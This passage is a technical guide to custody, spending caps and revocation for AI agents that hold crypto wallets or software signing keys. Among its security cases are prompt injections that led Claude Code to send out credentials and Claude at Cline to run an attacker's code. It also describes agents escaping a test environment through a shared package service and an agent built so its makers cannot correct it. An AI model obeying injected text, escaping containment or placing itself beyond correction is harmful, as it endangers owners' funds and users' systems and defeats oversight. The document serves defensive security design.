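The formula assumes that every way of losing money counts toward the cap. The most common exception is a token approval, which moves no money itself and so counts as zero under a simple cap. The withdrawal it permits can happen weeks after the owner has revoked the agent's key.

In June 2026, attackers exploited unused token approvals to steal from JaredFromSubway, a trading bot that profits from the order of transactions in a block. According to Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of June 2026*, they set up fake tokens and trading pools that tricked the bot into approving withdrawals by their programs. BlockSec explains that the bot didn't check whether a trade had used up its approval and didn't cancel what was left. These approvals accumulated until the attackers used them to withdraw the bot's tokens. One wallet lost about 1,475 ether in token form and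 4.9 million dollar-linked tokens. The operator reported a total loss of about $15 million, while Halborn estimated $7.5 million.

BlockSec notes that simulations had made such trades look profitable. It recommends keeping a strict list of programs that may receive approvals, checking after every trade, and revoking any approvals that remain. The policy should also count the full amount of an approval against the cap, so that an unlimited approval would exceed any cap.

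A trade at a bad price can also get around a cap. An owner might exclude trades from the $500 daily cap, because the account receives something in return, and let the agent trade up to $20,000 a day. If an attacker gets the agent to pay $20,000 for tokens worth $2,000, the account loses $18,000 and none of it counts toward the cap. Patlan and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this without tampering with the agent, by using fake social media accounts to make a token look popular and then selling it to the agent at the inflated price.

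The owner can count the whole amount sold toward the cap, which restores the bound but limits trading. Otherwise, the policy should set a minimum amount the account must receive in return, based on a price source that an attacker can't easily manipulate. A small trading pool is a poor source because one large order can change its price.

A spending cap doesn't help if the agent can edit its own policy. One request could raise a $500 cap to $500,000, add a payee or register a second session key without limits. In the Bybit attack, the attackers needed only one approved transaction to replace the account's rules. Policy changes should require the owner's key. Changes that loosen the policy should also wait a day or two, so the owner has time to cancel them, while changes that tighten it should take effect immediately. The same rules should apply to indirect changes, such as the one made through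 Grok's membership token.

Some spending caps cover only one asset. ERC-8196 states its maximums in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but a USDC payment usually sends no ether. An account that applied these maximums literally would let the agent send any amount of USDC. Similarly, a cap on ether or dollar tokens wouldn't have covered Grok's 3 billion DRB. The simplest remedy is to reject transfers of any asset the policy doesn't name. The policy should also limit network fees, because a hostile agent can waste money on them even when every payment fails.

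A signer should count a payment toward a spending limit when it signs, not when the network confirms the payment. Otherwise a thief could get fifty $300 payments signed in the first minute, before any of them counted toward the limit.

### Rules outside the model or better models

These rules take effort to write and maintain, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues against relying on a better-trained model to make them unnecessary. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate program, the reference monitor, checks every action against an explicit policy before it happens.

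Their evidence includes eleven attacks on real products. In one, text hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret credentials and send them out through a network command. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had not included this one. The researchers argue that tighter permissions and control over where secrets may flow could have prevented the attack.

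They concede that training substantially reduces successful attacks. But they object that a model's behavior can vary between runs, that attackers can keep changing their wording, and that natural-language instructions are often ambiguous about what the owner has allowed.

Patlan and colleagues put more hope in training. They call user confirmation a last resort and regard training models to have a sense of financial duty as the more general solution. The 1.7 percent success rate they report for attackers is impressively low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1.7 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about an 82 percent chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. A cap limits how much a successful attempt can take, no matter how many attempts came before it.

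*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) compares the two approaches. In its tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated a test wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained a malicious instruction. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool. Opus also declined a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership. Haiku tried to go along with both, but a safety filter in its software blocked the calls.

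Both models tried to deposit coins with a fraudulent service for moving coins between networks, which appeared in the documentation they read. The researchers' rule checker blocked the deposit, and so did a simple list of permitted addresses. Language models acting as judges allowed an equivalent transaction. The experiment can't give reliable rates, because each model ran each task only once and was told that it was on a test network. The result is still a good reason not to use a second language model as the only check on the first.

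The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared package service that would make outside requests for them. The paper concludes that the rules covered too few of the possible routes, not that containment is hopeless. For a wallet, this means looking for every route to a signature, including dashboards, old session keys and approvals.

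The case for outside rules is stronger for payments than for agents in general. According to the paper, nobody can yet reliably turn an instruction like "don't share sensitive data" into a formal policy, partly because "sensitive" depends on the situation. Amounts, addresses and dates don't have this problem, and an owner can list five suppliers and set a daily limit in a few minutes. Such rules don't test whether a purchase is worthwhile. If the agent keeps buying useless weather data from an approved seller for $20 a week, every payment will pass, and only a better model or an attentive owner will stop the purchases.

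## Taking the authority back

A spending cap limits the total loss only if the owner eventually ends the agent's authority. Shutting down the agent doesn't do that, because a thief may have copied its credential or key to another machine. The owner has to change something the thief can't reach, such as the signer's settings, the other key shares or the account's rules.

### How to revoke each design

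In an HSM or a cloud key service, an administrator can disable either the agent's credential or the key itself. Disabling the credential stops only that agent, so the company's other programs keep running. Disabling the key locks out everyone, including the company, but it also blocks any other credential the thief has stolen or created. If the company doesn't know how far an intruder got, it should disable the key first and turn it back on after checking every credential. It should not delete the key, because then nobody could move the money in the account.

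Either change takes a few minutes, but stolen temporary credentials can keep working afterward. Some services check only a token's expiry date, so a one-hour token may work until the hour is up unless the administrator also disables the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that anyone who obtains such a token can use it. It points to DPoP, a protocol that makes whoever presents a token prove that they also have a particular key. This stops someone who found the token in a log, but not an intruder who is still on the agent's host and can use that key too.

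The agent also needs its own credential. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their personal or company logins. If the agent uses the administrator's login, disabling that login also locks out the person who has to handle the emergency.

With an enclave service, the account holder revokes the agent's credential through the provider. This also takes minutes, as long as the provider's website works. If the website fails while the signer keeps running, a thief can go on spending up to the caps. The company should therefore ask the provider for a second way to stop signing, and test it before putting money in the wallet.

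One solution is a smart account with two keys, which Crossmint's *The AI Agent Wallet Problem* (2025) recommends. The agent's key stays in an enclave and works only within the account's rules. The owner holds the other key and can use it to halt the agent, withdraw the money or change the permissions, even when the enclave's provider is down. Crossmint sells such wallets, but it fairly points out that if the only key is inside an enclave and only the agent can use it, the developer has to build in a "backdoor" before the owner can regain control.

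With threshold signing, the policy server can stop co-signing for the agent within seconds. The company then removes the agent's old share through a refresh, in which the policy server and the owner's device create new shares of the same key and give one to a clean host. The computation is quick, but fetching the owner's device from a safe may take hours. The company should check in advance that its software can refresh the shares without the agent's old host.

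The thief still has the agent's old share and could complete the key with a second old one, perhaps from a forgotten backup of the policy server. Changing the arrangement to three of five holders doesn't help, because any two of the original shares still produce the same key. Every holder has to destroy its old share and all copies, including those in backups and saved virtual machine images, though none can prove it has done so. If the company can't account for every copy, it should move the money to a new key, as it would after a seed phrase leak.

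With a smart account, the owner cancels the session key by signing a transaction, which takes effect once it is in a block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so this normally takes less than a minute if the owner offers a high enough fee. The thief may see the pending cancellation and pay a higher fee to get one last payment in first, but the account still limits that payment. If the session key works on several networks, the owner has to cancel it on each one.

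The times below are estimates for an owner who has prepared.

| Design | Who must act | How long it takes | What a thief can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM or cloud key service | An administrator | Minutes, or longer if temporary tokens keep working | Obtain any signature the credential permits |
| Enclave service | The account holder, through the provider | Minutes, or unknown during an outage | Spend within the caps |
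| Threshold signing | The policy server's operator, then the remaining holders | Seconds to stop co-signing, minutes to hours to refresh | Obtain signatures the policy server approves, until it stops |
| Smart account | Whoever has the owner's key | Usually under a minute, plus the time to fetch the key | Spend what is left of the cap |

### What outlives revocation

Disabling a stolen credential does not cancel transactions the thief has already used it to get signed. With an ordinary Ethereum account, the owner has to invalidate those transactions by using up their transaction numbers. A smart account handles this better because it checks the session key when the payment executes, so a payment signed on Monday fails on Tuesday if the owner has cancelled the key in between.

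Token permits are harder to cancel. A permit is a signed message that lets another address withdraw tokens, and anyone who has it can submit it later. Tokens usually number their permits separately from the account's transactions, so using up transaction numbers doesn't cancel a permit. A permit doesn't appear on the blockchain until someone submits it, and a signer's log that contains only digests won't show what the message allowed. If the company can't rule out an unused permit, it should move the tokens to another account. The signing policy can prevent this problem by rejecting permits or requiring them to expire within a few minutes.

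In *EIP-7702*, a 2024 forum discussion of an early draft of that Ethereum standard, one commenter makes the same point about signatures in general. Deleting a wallet from a browser erases the key on that computer, but it can't withdraw a signature that is already public.

Ordinary token approvals also outlast the session key, but they are visible on the blockchain, so the owner can list them and cancel each one.

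The agent may also have passed some of its authority to others. Suppose it can spend $500 a day and has delegated $100 of that to a research agent. If the delegation manager checks every link back to the owner, cancelling the agent's own delegation also stops the research agent. But if the agent registered a separate session key for the research agent, that key keeps working until the owner cancels it too. The simplest policy is to forbid agents from delegating or registering keys. An owner who allows either needs a list of everyone who received authority.

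Outside cryptocurrency, removing an agent's public key from a server blocks its next login but usually doesn't end any open sessions. The administrator has to close those sessions and look for other keys the agent may have added.

### The key that survives an upgrade

An owner who gave an agent a seed phrase may hope to limit the agent afterwards by upgrading the account, and EIP-7702 seems to offer a way. The owner signs an authorization naming a program, and the network stores a pointer to that program in the account. The account can then accept session keys and enforce spending caps, much like a smart account.

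The original private key still works after the upgrade. It can sign transactions, choose a different program or remove the program at any time, as *EIP-7702 Smart Wallet Security* (rya-sge, 2026) explains. Nethermind's *EIP-7702 Attack Surfaces* warns that anyone who obtains the key has full control of the account.

If the company adds a $500 daily cap in this way, the cap limits the new session keys but not an agent that still has the seed phrase. That agent can send $20,000 in an ordinary transaction, which the network checks only against the original key. A program that requires three signatures would not help, because the agent could use the original key to bypass that too.

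Zelcore, a wallet company, warns that the authorization has no automatic expiry, so the program keeps its access to the account until the owner replaces the program or signs another authorization that clears the pointer. Clearing the pointer doesn't erase the program's saved data. If the owner later returns to the same program, forgotten session keys may work again, so the owner should cancel them before removing the program.

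Guo and Consigny (2024), in *EIP-7851*, propose a way to disable the original key permanently. Under their draft, the account's program could tell the network to reject all transactions and authorizations signed with that key. The program could still be replaced under its own rules, but nobody could restore the old key. Token programs would still accept permits signed with the disabled key, because they check permits themselves. Guo and Consigny write that fixing this needs a separate proposal.

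For now, the company has to move its money to a new account. A smart account that was a program from the beginning has no such original key, and its owner key can usually be replaced. The agent must never have had the new key or the seed phrase it comes from.

### Export and recovery

Revoking the agent's credential doesn't stop anyone who has already exported the private key from a wallet service, because their copy works without the provider. Some threshold wallets also allow export by combining the shares, which creates the whole key that threshold signing was meant to avoid. Refreshing the shares doesn't disable that key. After a break-in, the company should check the export log first and move the money if it finds an export it can't explain.

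Recovery features create the same risk because they let someone regain control without the usual credential. A provider may keep an encrypted file with all the shares, or send a recovery code by email. A thief who can read the file or the mailbox can regain control after the company has revoked everything else.

Restoring a backup can accidentally undo a revocation. If the company restores its policy server from last month's copy, the server may again accept a login that the company disabled last week. The company should keep a separate list of revoked credentials and apply it after every restoration.

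Turning off all recovery would prevent these problems, but one lost device could then lock the owner out forever. A better option is a recovery process that takes two days and alerts the owner through several channels, so the owner has time to cancel a thief's attempt. Someone who has lost a key can usually wait that long.

### An agent that its makers locked themselves out of

Some developers want an agent whose authority nobody can take back. In October 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, an Ethereum research organization, launched TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Phala, a company that sells enclave services, dates the launch to October 29.

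Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains why the team wanted to show that only the agent had its passwords and key. Other AI accounts on X had human operators who could write posts themselves, and followers had no way to tell whether a post came from the AI or its operator. A promise by the operators to forget the password would prove nothing.

Creating the wallet was easy because the program generated its private key inside an Intel TDX enclave and never sent it out. The X account took more work because the developers already had its password.

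1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one generated in the enclave.
2. It then changed the X account's password, linked that account to the email address, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It produced an attestation containing the X account's name, so that outsiders could compare the running code with the published source.
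4. It obtained a token for posting on X and began to post every 30 minutes.

Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials to a log so that an administrator could recover the account or hand it to another AI. Nous Research describes no such release for the wallet key, which it says never leaves the enclave. The developers could also turn off the machine at any time, but that would not have given them the money in the wallet.

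With this design, outsiders don't have to trust the operator, who might otherwise redirect the agent and take their deposits, but nobody can correct the agent's mistakes.

TEE_HEE was less independent than its makers' language suggests. X could still suspend the account. The language model ran outside the enclave, and the team relied on OpenRouter, a commercial router, to pass on the model's answers honestly. Whoever controlled those answers could have influenced every post. Since the TEE.fail attack of 2025, the enclave also looks like weaker protection against an operator with physical access to the server.

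The team's steps are also a useful checklist for an owner who wants to take an account back. The team had to find every way a person could get back in, and the owner has to do the same for the agent or a thief. Changing the password alone doesn't disconnect apps, end open sessions or change the recovery address.

### Which harms depend on custody?

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that agents with this access could cause harm that nobody can stop or undo. The position paper, first published in 2025 and revised in February 2026, gives the example of an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a program on a blockchain. No bank can freeze the scheme, nobody can delete the program, and investigators may not be able to tell who started it.

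They name three new routes to harm. "Autonomy" means that no bank or government may be able to block or reverse the agent's payments. "Anonymity" means that addresses don't reveal who, or what, controls them. "Automaticity" refers to programs that pay on their own once someone meets a condition, which would let an agent hire criminals who have no reason to trust it.

Better custody would address only part of this. If the company can revoke its agent's authority, it can prevent further payments but can't recover money already sent. Revocation also won't shut down the pyramid scheme, which can keep taking deposits without its creator. If the scheme pays its proceeds into an account the company controls, the company can stop the agent from spending them and try to return the money. If nobody outside an enclave can use the key, the company can't do either.

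A bounty offered by a blockchain program can stay open after the agent shuts down. Revoking the agent's authority is then too late, but a signing policy that forbids the agent from creating programs would prevent the problem. Pseudonymity hardly depends on custody, although a wallet provider that keeps customer records may be able to help investigators.

The owner's choice of custody makes little difference in two cases. A criminal who runs an agent for fraud won't revoke its authority, and an agent that can generate its own key pair can receive money in an account its owner doesn't know about. Marino and Juels note that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has tested whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet, as part of checking whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves.

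The paper concedes that exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, that the issuers of the dollar tokens USDC and Tether can freeze funds, and that some blockchain programs have "escape hatches" that let someone intervene. The paper also recommends spending limits, requirements for several signatures, and kill switches. Its argument is mostly conceptual, with no estimate of how often agents cause such harm. The argument is most convincing for agents like TEE_HEE that have real money and no time limit, and weaker for a company agent with a spending cap and an owner who can cancel its key.

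### What Consensys asked NIST to do

In January 2026, NIST published a Federal Register (2026) notice asking for comments on the security of AI agents. Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask wallet, replied on March 9. In its summary of the letter, Consensys urges NIST to distinguish in guidance between agents with unrestricted custody of a key and agents that act through revocable delegations with set limits, because it argues that the two have fundamentally different risks.

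The distinction is useful, even though Consensys sells tools for such delegations and would benefit from it. An owner can cancel a delegation, and any approvals or extra keys that came from it, without giving up the account, whereas a copied key works until the owner abandons the account. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, also listed weak ways of revoking access among the failures it sees in agent systems. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive comments and describe a large group that wanted agents to have their own identities, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. They also warn that the company whose design NIST chooses could gain a lasting advantage over competitors.

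NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that existing security practices need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance and promote standards, among other things.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), dated October 27, 2026, lists ten design principles that are the closest NIST has come to Consensys's position. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. A seed phrase gives an agent full, permanent access to a wallet, and that access can't be revoked.

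The principles come from a separate NIST project on agent identity and are not a direct reply to Consensys. The project began with a paper in which NIST asked, among other things, how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In its August post, the project criticizes shared logins and long-lived credentials but doesn't mention wallets or seed phrases. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide. Until the guide is published, a company that runs a wallet for an agent has to write its own revocation procedure.

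### A revocation drill

The company can test that procedure by staging a theft, using NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as a framework. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but it says its practices may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include securing evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent.

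The company should use a separate wallet with the same setup and a few dollars in it.

1. A colleague copies the test agent's credential to another computer and plays the thief. Before the alarm, they save a signed transaction that they haven't sent, obtain a small token approval and pass some authority to a second agent.
2. The colleague starts requesting payments of one cent every ten seconds to an address the company owns, and notes the time.
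3. Whoever is on duty has to notice, decide what to do and revoke the authority. They should save the logs before wiping the agent's host.
4. The colleague tries everything saved in step 1.
5. The owner makes a payment with their own key, first in the usual way and then without using the provider's website.
6. The company gives a clean agent a new credential and checks that the old one still fails.

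A settings page may show a credential as disabled while the signer still accepts it. The regular one-cent payments check for this, and the last one to succeed shows when the authority ended.

| What to measure | What to do about a poor result |
|---|---|
| Time from the first false payment until someone notices | Add alerts for unusual payments |
| Time from noticing to the last successful payment | Shorten the procedure or give more people permission to carry it out |
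| Number of saved rights that still work | Add them to the procedure, or forbid them in the signing policy |
| Whether the owner can pay without the provider | Set up a second route, or keep less money in the wallet |
| Time until a clean agent works again | Prepare a spare host and credential |

Suppose someone notices the theft after 5 hours and 40 minutes and revokes the credential 12 minutes later. Revoking it faster would save a few minutes, while a good alert could save several hours. The company should use the full 5 hours and 52 minutes when it calculates how much a thief could take under its spending cap.

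The organization should repeat the drill after changing providers, adding a blockchain or losing an employee who had access. At least one drill should start on a weekend, with the usual administrator unavailable and the hardware wallet locked in the office.

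## Choosing a design: three worked examples

The four questions about custody have different answers for each arrangement. The table assumes that the owner has set each one up correctly.

| Arrangement | Can anyone copy the key? | What can one signature do? | Who can take the authority back? | What if someone loses a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed phrase given to the agent | Yes, from the host, the context window or a log | Anything in any account of the wallet | Nobody; the owner has to move everything | A paper copy restores the wallet |
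| Small prefunded wallet | Yes | Spend the balance and use any approvals | Nobody; the owner moves what is left and stops refilling | The owner loses the balance at most |
| Dedicated device | No, if the key is non-exportable | Whatever the agent's credential permits, or whatever a person confirms | An administrator, or the person who holds the device | The key is gone unless there is a backup device |
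| Enclave signer | Only through a flaw, an export or physical access | Whatever the signer's rules permit | The account holder, through the provider | Payments stop during an outage |
| Threshold signing | Only with enough shares | Whatever enough holders agree to sign | The other holders | Signing continues while enough shares remain |
| Smart account with a session key | The session key perhaps, but it works only within limits | Whatever the account's rules permit | Whoever has the owner's key | The owner registers a new session key |

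An owner can combine a smart account with a dedicated device, an enclave or threshold signing, because the account's limits apply wherever the session key is stored. Commercial products often mix arrangements, so a product's label is a poor guide to answering the four questions. Alchemy, which sells a competing product, reports that the wallet company Privy keeps keys in enclaves, splits them into pieces, and applies rules and human approvals before the agent can get a signature. Circle offers agent wallets that combine two-of-two threshold signing with spending policies set by the owner.

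The three examples below use invented amounts, except where a source is named.

### An agent that buys data

Suppose a research firm's agent buys market data from many different websites. It spends $25 a day from a wallet that holds $200.

The agent pays through x402, the protocol for automatic payments to web services. Documentation from Dfns describes the steps. When the agent requests data, the website replies with a price, a token and a payment address. The agent passes these to a signer, which checks them against its policy and signs a payment authorization. The agent then repeats its request with the signature attached, and the website submits the authorization to the network and pays the network fee. The key therefore only has to sign small USDC authorizations, and the wallet needs no ether. Each authorization is for one recipient and one amount, and the token's program accepts it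 only once, so it is much safer than an open-ended token approval. It should also expire within a few minutes.

A small prefunded wallet is the best choice here. The firm generates a new seed phrase, writes it on paper, and stores only the wallet's private key on the agent's host. The $200 lasts eight days, so an employee can refill the wallet once a week, after comparing the payments with the data the agent received. The agent's software can refuse any payment above $2, which catches some mistakes but doesn't restrict a thief who has copied the key. To end the agent's authority, the employee moves the balance to a new wallet and stops refilling the old one.

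A leaked key can cost the firm up to $200, or $400 if the employee refills the wallet once before noticing. A fraudulent website that manipulates the agent can cost the same, because no program outside the agent checks the recipient. An agent that exceeds its permission can waste the balance on data nobody wanted. It may also look for more money when the wallet is empty, so the firm should keep other credentials off the host. The design doesn't depend on a custody provider. If the host breaks down, the firm restores the wallet from the paper copy, but if that is missing too, it loses the $200.

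A hosted enclave wallet with a daily cap is a reasonable alternative, but the cap's value depends on how soon the firm notices a theft. With a $25 cap, a thief can take at most $100 if the firm notices after three days. After seven days the limit is $200, the whole balance, so a firm that checks once a week gains nothing from the cap. The enclave wallet becomes the better choice if a script refills the balance automatically, if the firm runs many such agents, or if the agent buys from only a few sellers, because the signer can then reject payments to anyone else.

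A smart account may not enforce the daily cap on x402 payments. In the common payment method, the token's program checks the signature and moves the money without running the account's payment function. The program may call the account to validate the signature, but the standard for that check doesn't let the account update a running total of spending. With a delegation, the payment would be subject to the account's rules. MetaMask documents a way to make x402 payments with limited permissions, but r402, a software library for the protocol, lists the delegation method as not implemented. The firm would have to check which methods its sellers accept.

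### An agent that rebalances a treasury

Suppose a foundation has $2 million, half in ether and half in USDC. When prices move, its agent trades one for the other to restore the even split, selling up to $20,000 a day. A few times a year, the foundation also pays a large grant or moves money to another network.

The agent has to sign trades and the token approvals they require. The foundation's three directors have to sign large payments, changes to the account's rules, and new session keys for the agent.

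The foundation should keep $200,000 in a trading account and $1.8 million in a reserve account that the agent can't use. If the trading account starts with $100,000 of each asset and every trade goes in the same direction, the agent can trade for five days before the directors have to refill the account. The two accounts should run different programs, so that one flaw doesn't expose both.

The trading account is a smart account, and an enclave signer holds the agent's session key. The signer can simulate each trade and compare it with current market prices. The account enforces the daily limit, which follows Gong's advice to keep hard limits as close to the wallet as possible.

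The account should also check each trade's result before the transaction completes, as the test wallet in *Proof-Gated Signing* did. That wallet cancelled a trade unless it received at least 99 percent of the simulated amount. It also checked that no other tracked asset had decreased, that no excessive approvals remained, and that it still owned its programs. The foundation's account should also compare the price with one from an independent source.

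| Action | Who signs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine trade | The agent's session key | $20,000 sold per day, two tokens, three exchange programs, at least 99 percent of the market value in return |
| Payment of up to $100,000 | Two of three directors | $100,000 in total per week |
| Larger payment | Two of three directors | A 24-hour wait, during which any director can cancel |
| New rule, session key or delegation | Two of three directors | The same 24-hour wait, whatever the amount |

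The session key should expire after 30 days, and any one director should be able to cancel it immediately. The account should also reject permits signed with the session key, because they could move tokens without counting toward the limit.

### Who approves the large moves?

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes policies that require more approvals for larger transactions and use running totals to limit a series of smaller ones. The foundation needs the weekly total because a thief could otherwise split $500,000 into five payments that avoid the wait. Requiring all three directors to approve the largest payments would be stricter, but one lost device would block those payments. The 24-hour wait gives the third director a chance to object without making the payment depend on their device.

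Rule changes need the same wait even when they move no money, because a new delegation or account module can change who has authority later, as *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out.

To avoid a repeat of the Bybit theft, the signers shouldn't all rely on one service. The paper's design requires every group that can sign to include at least one honest participant who checks independently. The foundation therefore needs at least two of its three directors to check transactions without relying on the shared website, because if only one did, the other two could still approve a false payment together. One director could decode the transaction with a separate program on another computer, and another could confirm the address with the recipient by phone.

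The directors should keep a record of what they decided, because a threshold signature shows only that enough share holders cooperated, not that the organization authorized the payment (*ChainIT Transaction Truth*, 2026). In that paper's design, people approve the digest of the exact transaction, so a later change to the amount or the recipient invalidates the approval. The foundation can do the same by recording the digest in the minutes of the meeting that approved a grant.

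### What the foundation could lose

Suppose a theft starts at 11 p.m. on a Friday and a director cancels the session key 60 hours later. The thief can trade on four calendar days, so they can sell at most $80,000 worth of tokens.

| Failure | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the session key | About $800 (1 percent of $80,000) plus fees, or $80,000 if the price check also fails |
| Someone manipulates the agent | The same, plus any market loss from badly timed trades |
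| The agent exceeds its permission | The same, because it has the same limits |
| The enclave provider is hacked | The same, because the account enforces the limits |
| The enclave provider disappears | Trading stops until the directors register another key |
| The trading account's program has a flaw | $200,000 |
| The directors' website is hacked and two directors approve a false transaction | $2 million if nobody cancels it during the wait |

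The agent's limits cap the loss it can cause at 4 percent of the treasury, so most of the remaining risk comes from the directors' approvals. If the foundation has more money to spend on security, a separate program for checking large payments would help more than a better enclave.

On a network without smart accounts, threshold signing would be better. The foundation could split the trading key among the agent's host, a policy server and a director, and use a separate key for the reserve. The $20,000 limit would then depend on the policy server, and a thief with two shares could take the full $200,000. With a smart account, a foundation that doesn't trust any one enclave provider could divide the session key among servers run by different companies and keep the account's limits.

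Threshold signing would be a poor choice if the agent needed signatures in less than a second. *CrudiTEE* (2024) conservatively estimates that threshold signing across enclaves takes 1.06 seconds plus 0.463 seconds per participant, or about 2 seconds for two participants. A single key in an enclave would be faster, but an agent that rebalances daily can wait 2 seconds.

### An agent that releases software

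Suppose a small project publishes a software library. Its agent fixes bugs, writes release notes and prepares a new version about once a week. The project has to sign each version's digest so that users can check where it came from. One signature on a malicious version can harm everyone who installs it, and a spending cap can't limit that damage.

The project can let the agent prepare releases without giving it any signing authority.

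1. The agent proposes a change. It can't approve its own work or edit the build instructions.
2. One maintainer reviews the code, and another approves the release.
3. A fresh machine builds the approved source code and runs the tests. It uses no saved files from other builds.
4. A second company's service builds the same source code. The release continues only if both builds have the same digest.
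5. A separate job signs the digest and publishes the package. It runs no code from the project or from the packages it uses.

An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, shows why the agent needs to be separate from the release process. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how Cline used Anthropic's model Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it. A security researcher found that a malicious report title could make Claude run an attacker's code. The job that ran Claude couldn't publish anything, but it shared a cache (saved files that speed up later builds) with the job that published new versions. An attacker could put altered files in the cache to get the publishing credentials.

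On February 17, 2026, somebody used one of these credentials to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for, and was available for about eight hours. According to Rescana, a security company, users downloaded it about 4,000 times. Cline has since removed the AI sorting job, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced the permanent npm credential with short-lived ones. (npm is the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages.)

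### How Sigstore avoids a permanent key

Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, lets the release job sign without keeping a private key between releases. Its documentation describes the process.

1. The signing program generates a key pair in memory.
2. The build service gives the program an identity token, a short-lived statement of which project and job it is running.
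3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that connects the public key to that identity. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the package's digest and destroys the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log, records the digest, the signature and the time.

A user may install the package months after the certificate expires. Their software uses the time in the log to check that the signature was made during those 10 minutes. This largely removes the need to revoke certificates, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. A thief who breaks into the build machine a day later finds no key to copy.

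The user's software also has to check who signed. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), which uses Sigstore for a directory of AI agents, has the verifier check the certificate's issuer, compare the signer's identity with the expected publisher, and confirm that the signature is in the log. Without the identity check, an attacker could sign a malicious package under their own name and the software would accept it.

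Rekor only accepts additions. It repeatedly hashes its entries together until one value remains, then signs that value. An outsider who has saved an earlier value can check that nobody has changed or removed the older entries. But the log can still contain malicious releases. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that the log is useful mainly if somebody watches for unexpected entries. Trail of Bits helped develop rekor-monitor, a program that alerts maintainers when someone signs with their identity. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* gives a configuration that checks every hour.

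The project needs a second alert for versions that appear on npm without a matching log entry. The unauthorized Cline version was published with a stolen credential, outside the usual signing process, so a program that watched only the log could have missed it. An outside monitoring service flagged the version after 14 minutes, partly because it had no signed build record.

If the project checked for bad releases every hour and took half an hour to respond, a bad release would be limited to about 750 downloads at Cline's average rate of 500 an hour. The response time matters as much as the alert, and npm may not let the project delete the package.

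### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of popular programming libraries. They had put altered files into a cache that TanStack's release job later used. Code in those files read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the malicious versions. These versions had valid Sigstore signatures, even though the attackers hadn't stolen a permanent key or an npm credential.

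SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that the signed build records were accurate and named the right source repository and release job, so checking the identity would not have helped. npm's build records meet SLSA's Level 2, which shows where a package was built. Level 3 also requires that one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing secrets, which would have blocked this attack. A second build on separate machines would also have had a different digest. The release plan above addresses these two weaknesses with a separate signing job and a second build.

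SLSA notes that both release jobs had failed their tests, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert. Linsley (2026) writes in TanStack's *Postmortem* that outside researchers reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. TanStack couldn't delete most of them because npm doesn't allow the deletion of packages that others depend on, so it had to deprecate them and wait for npm to act. Linsley also regrets that nobody had to approve each publication.

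Code review needs protection too. In June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to bypass review and publish at least 32 malicious packages with valid build records, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. If a second person has to approve each release from their own account, one stolen account isn't enough to publish a malicious package.

### What the release agent could still cause

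A leaked key is useful to a thief only until its certificate expires, but a stolen identity token can be enough to publish a malicious version. An outsider who manipulates the agent can get it to propose harmful code, which puts users at risk if the maintainers miss it and both builds reproduce it. If the agent tries to publish on its own, the release rules stop it unless it finds a maintainer's login. In the worst case for each of these three failures, everyone who installs the version before the project withdraws it runs malicious code, and some may have their own passwords and keys stolen. The project can further limit the harm by offering each version to a small group of testers for a day before wider release.

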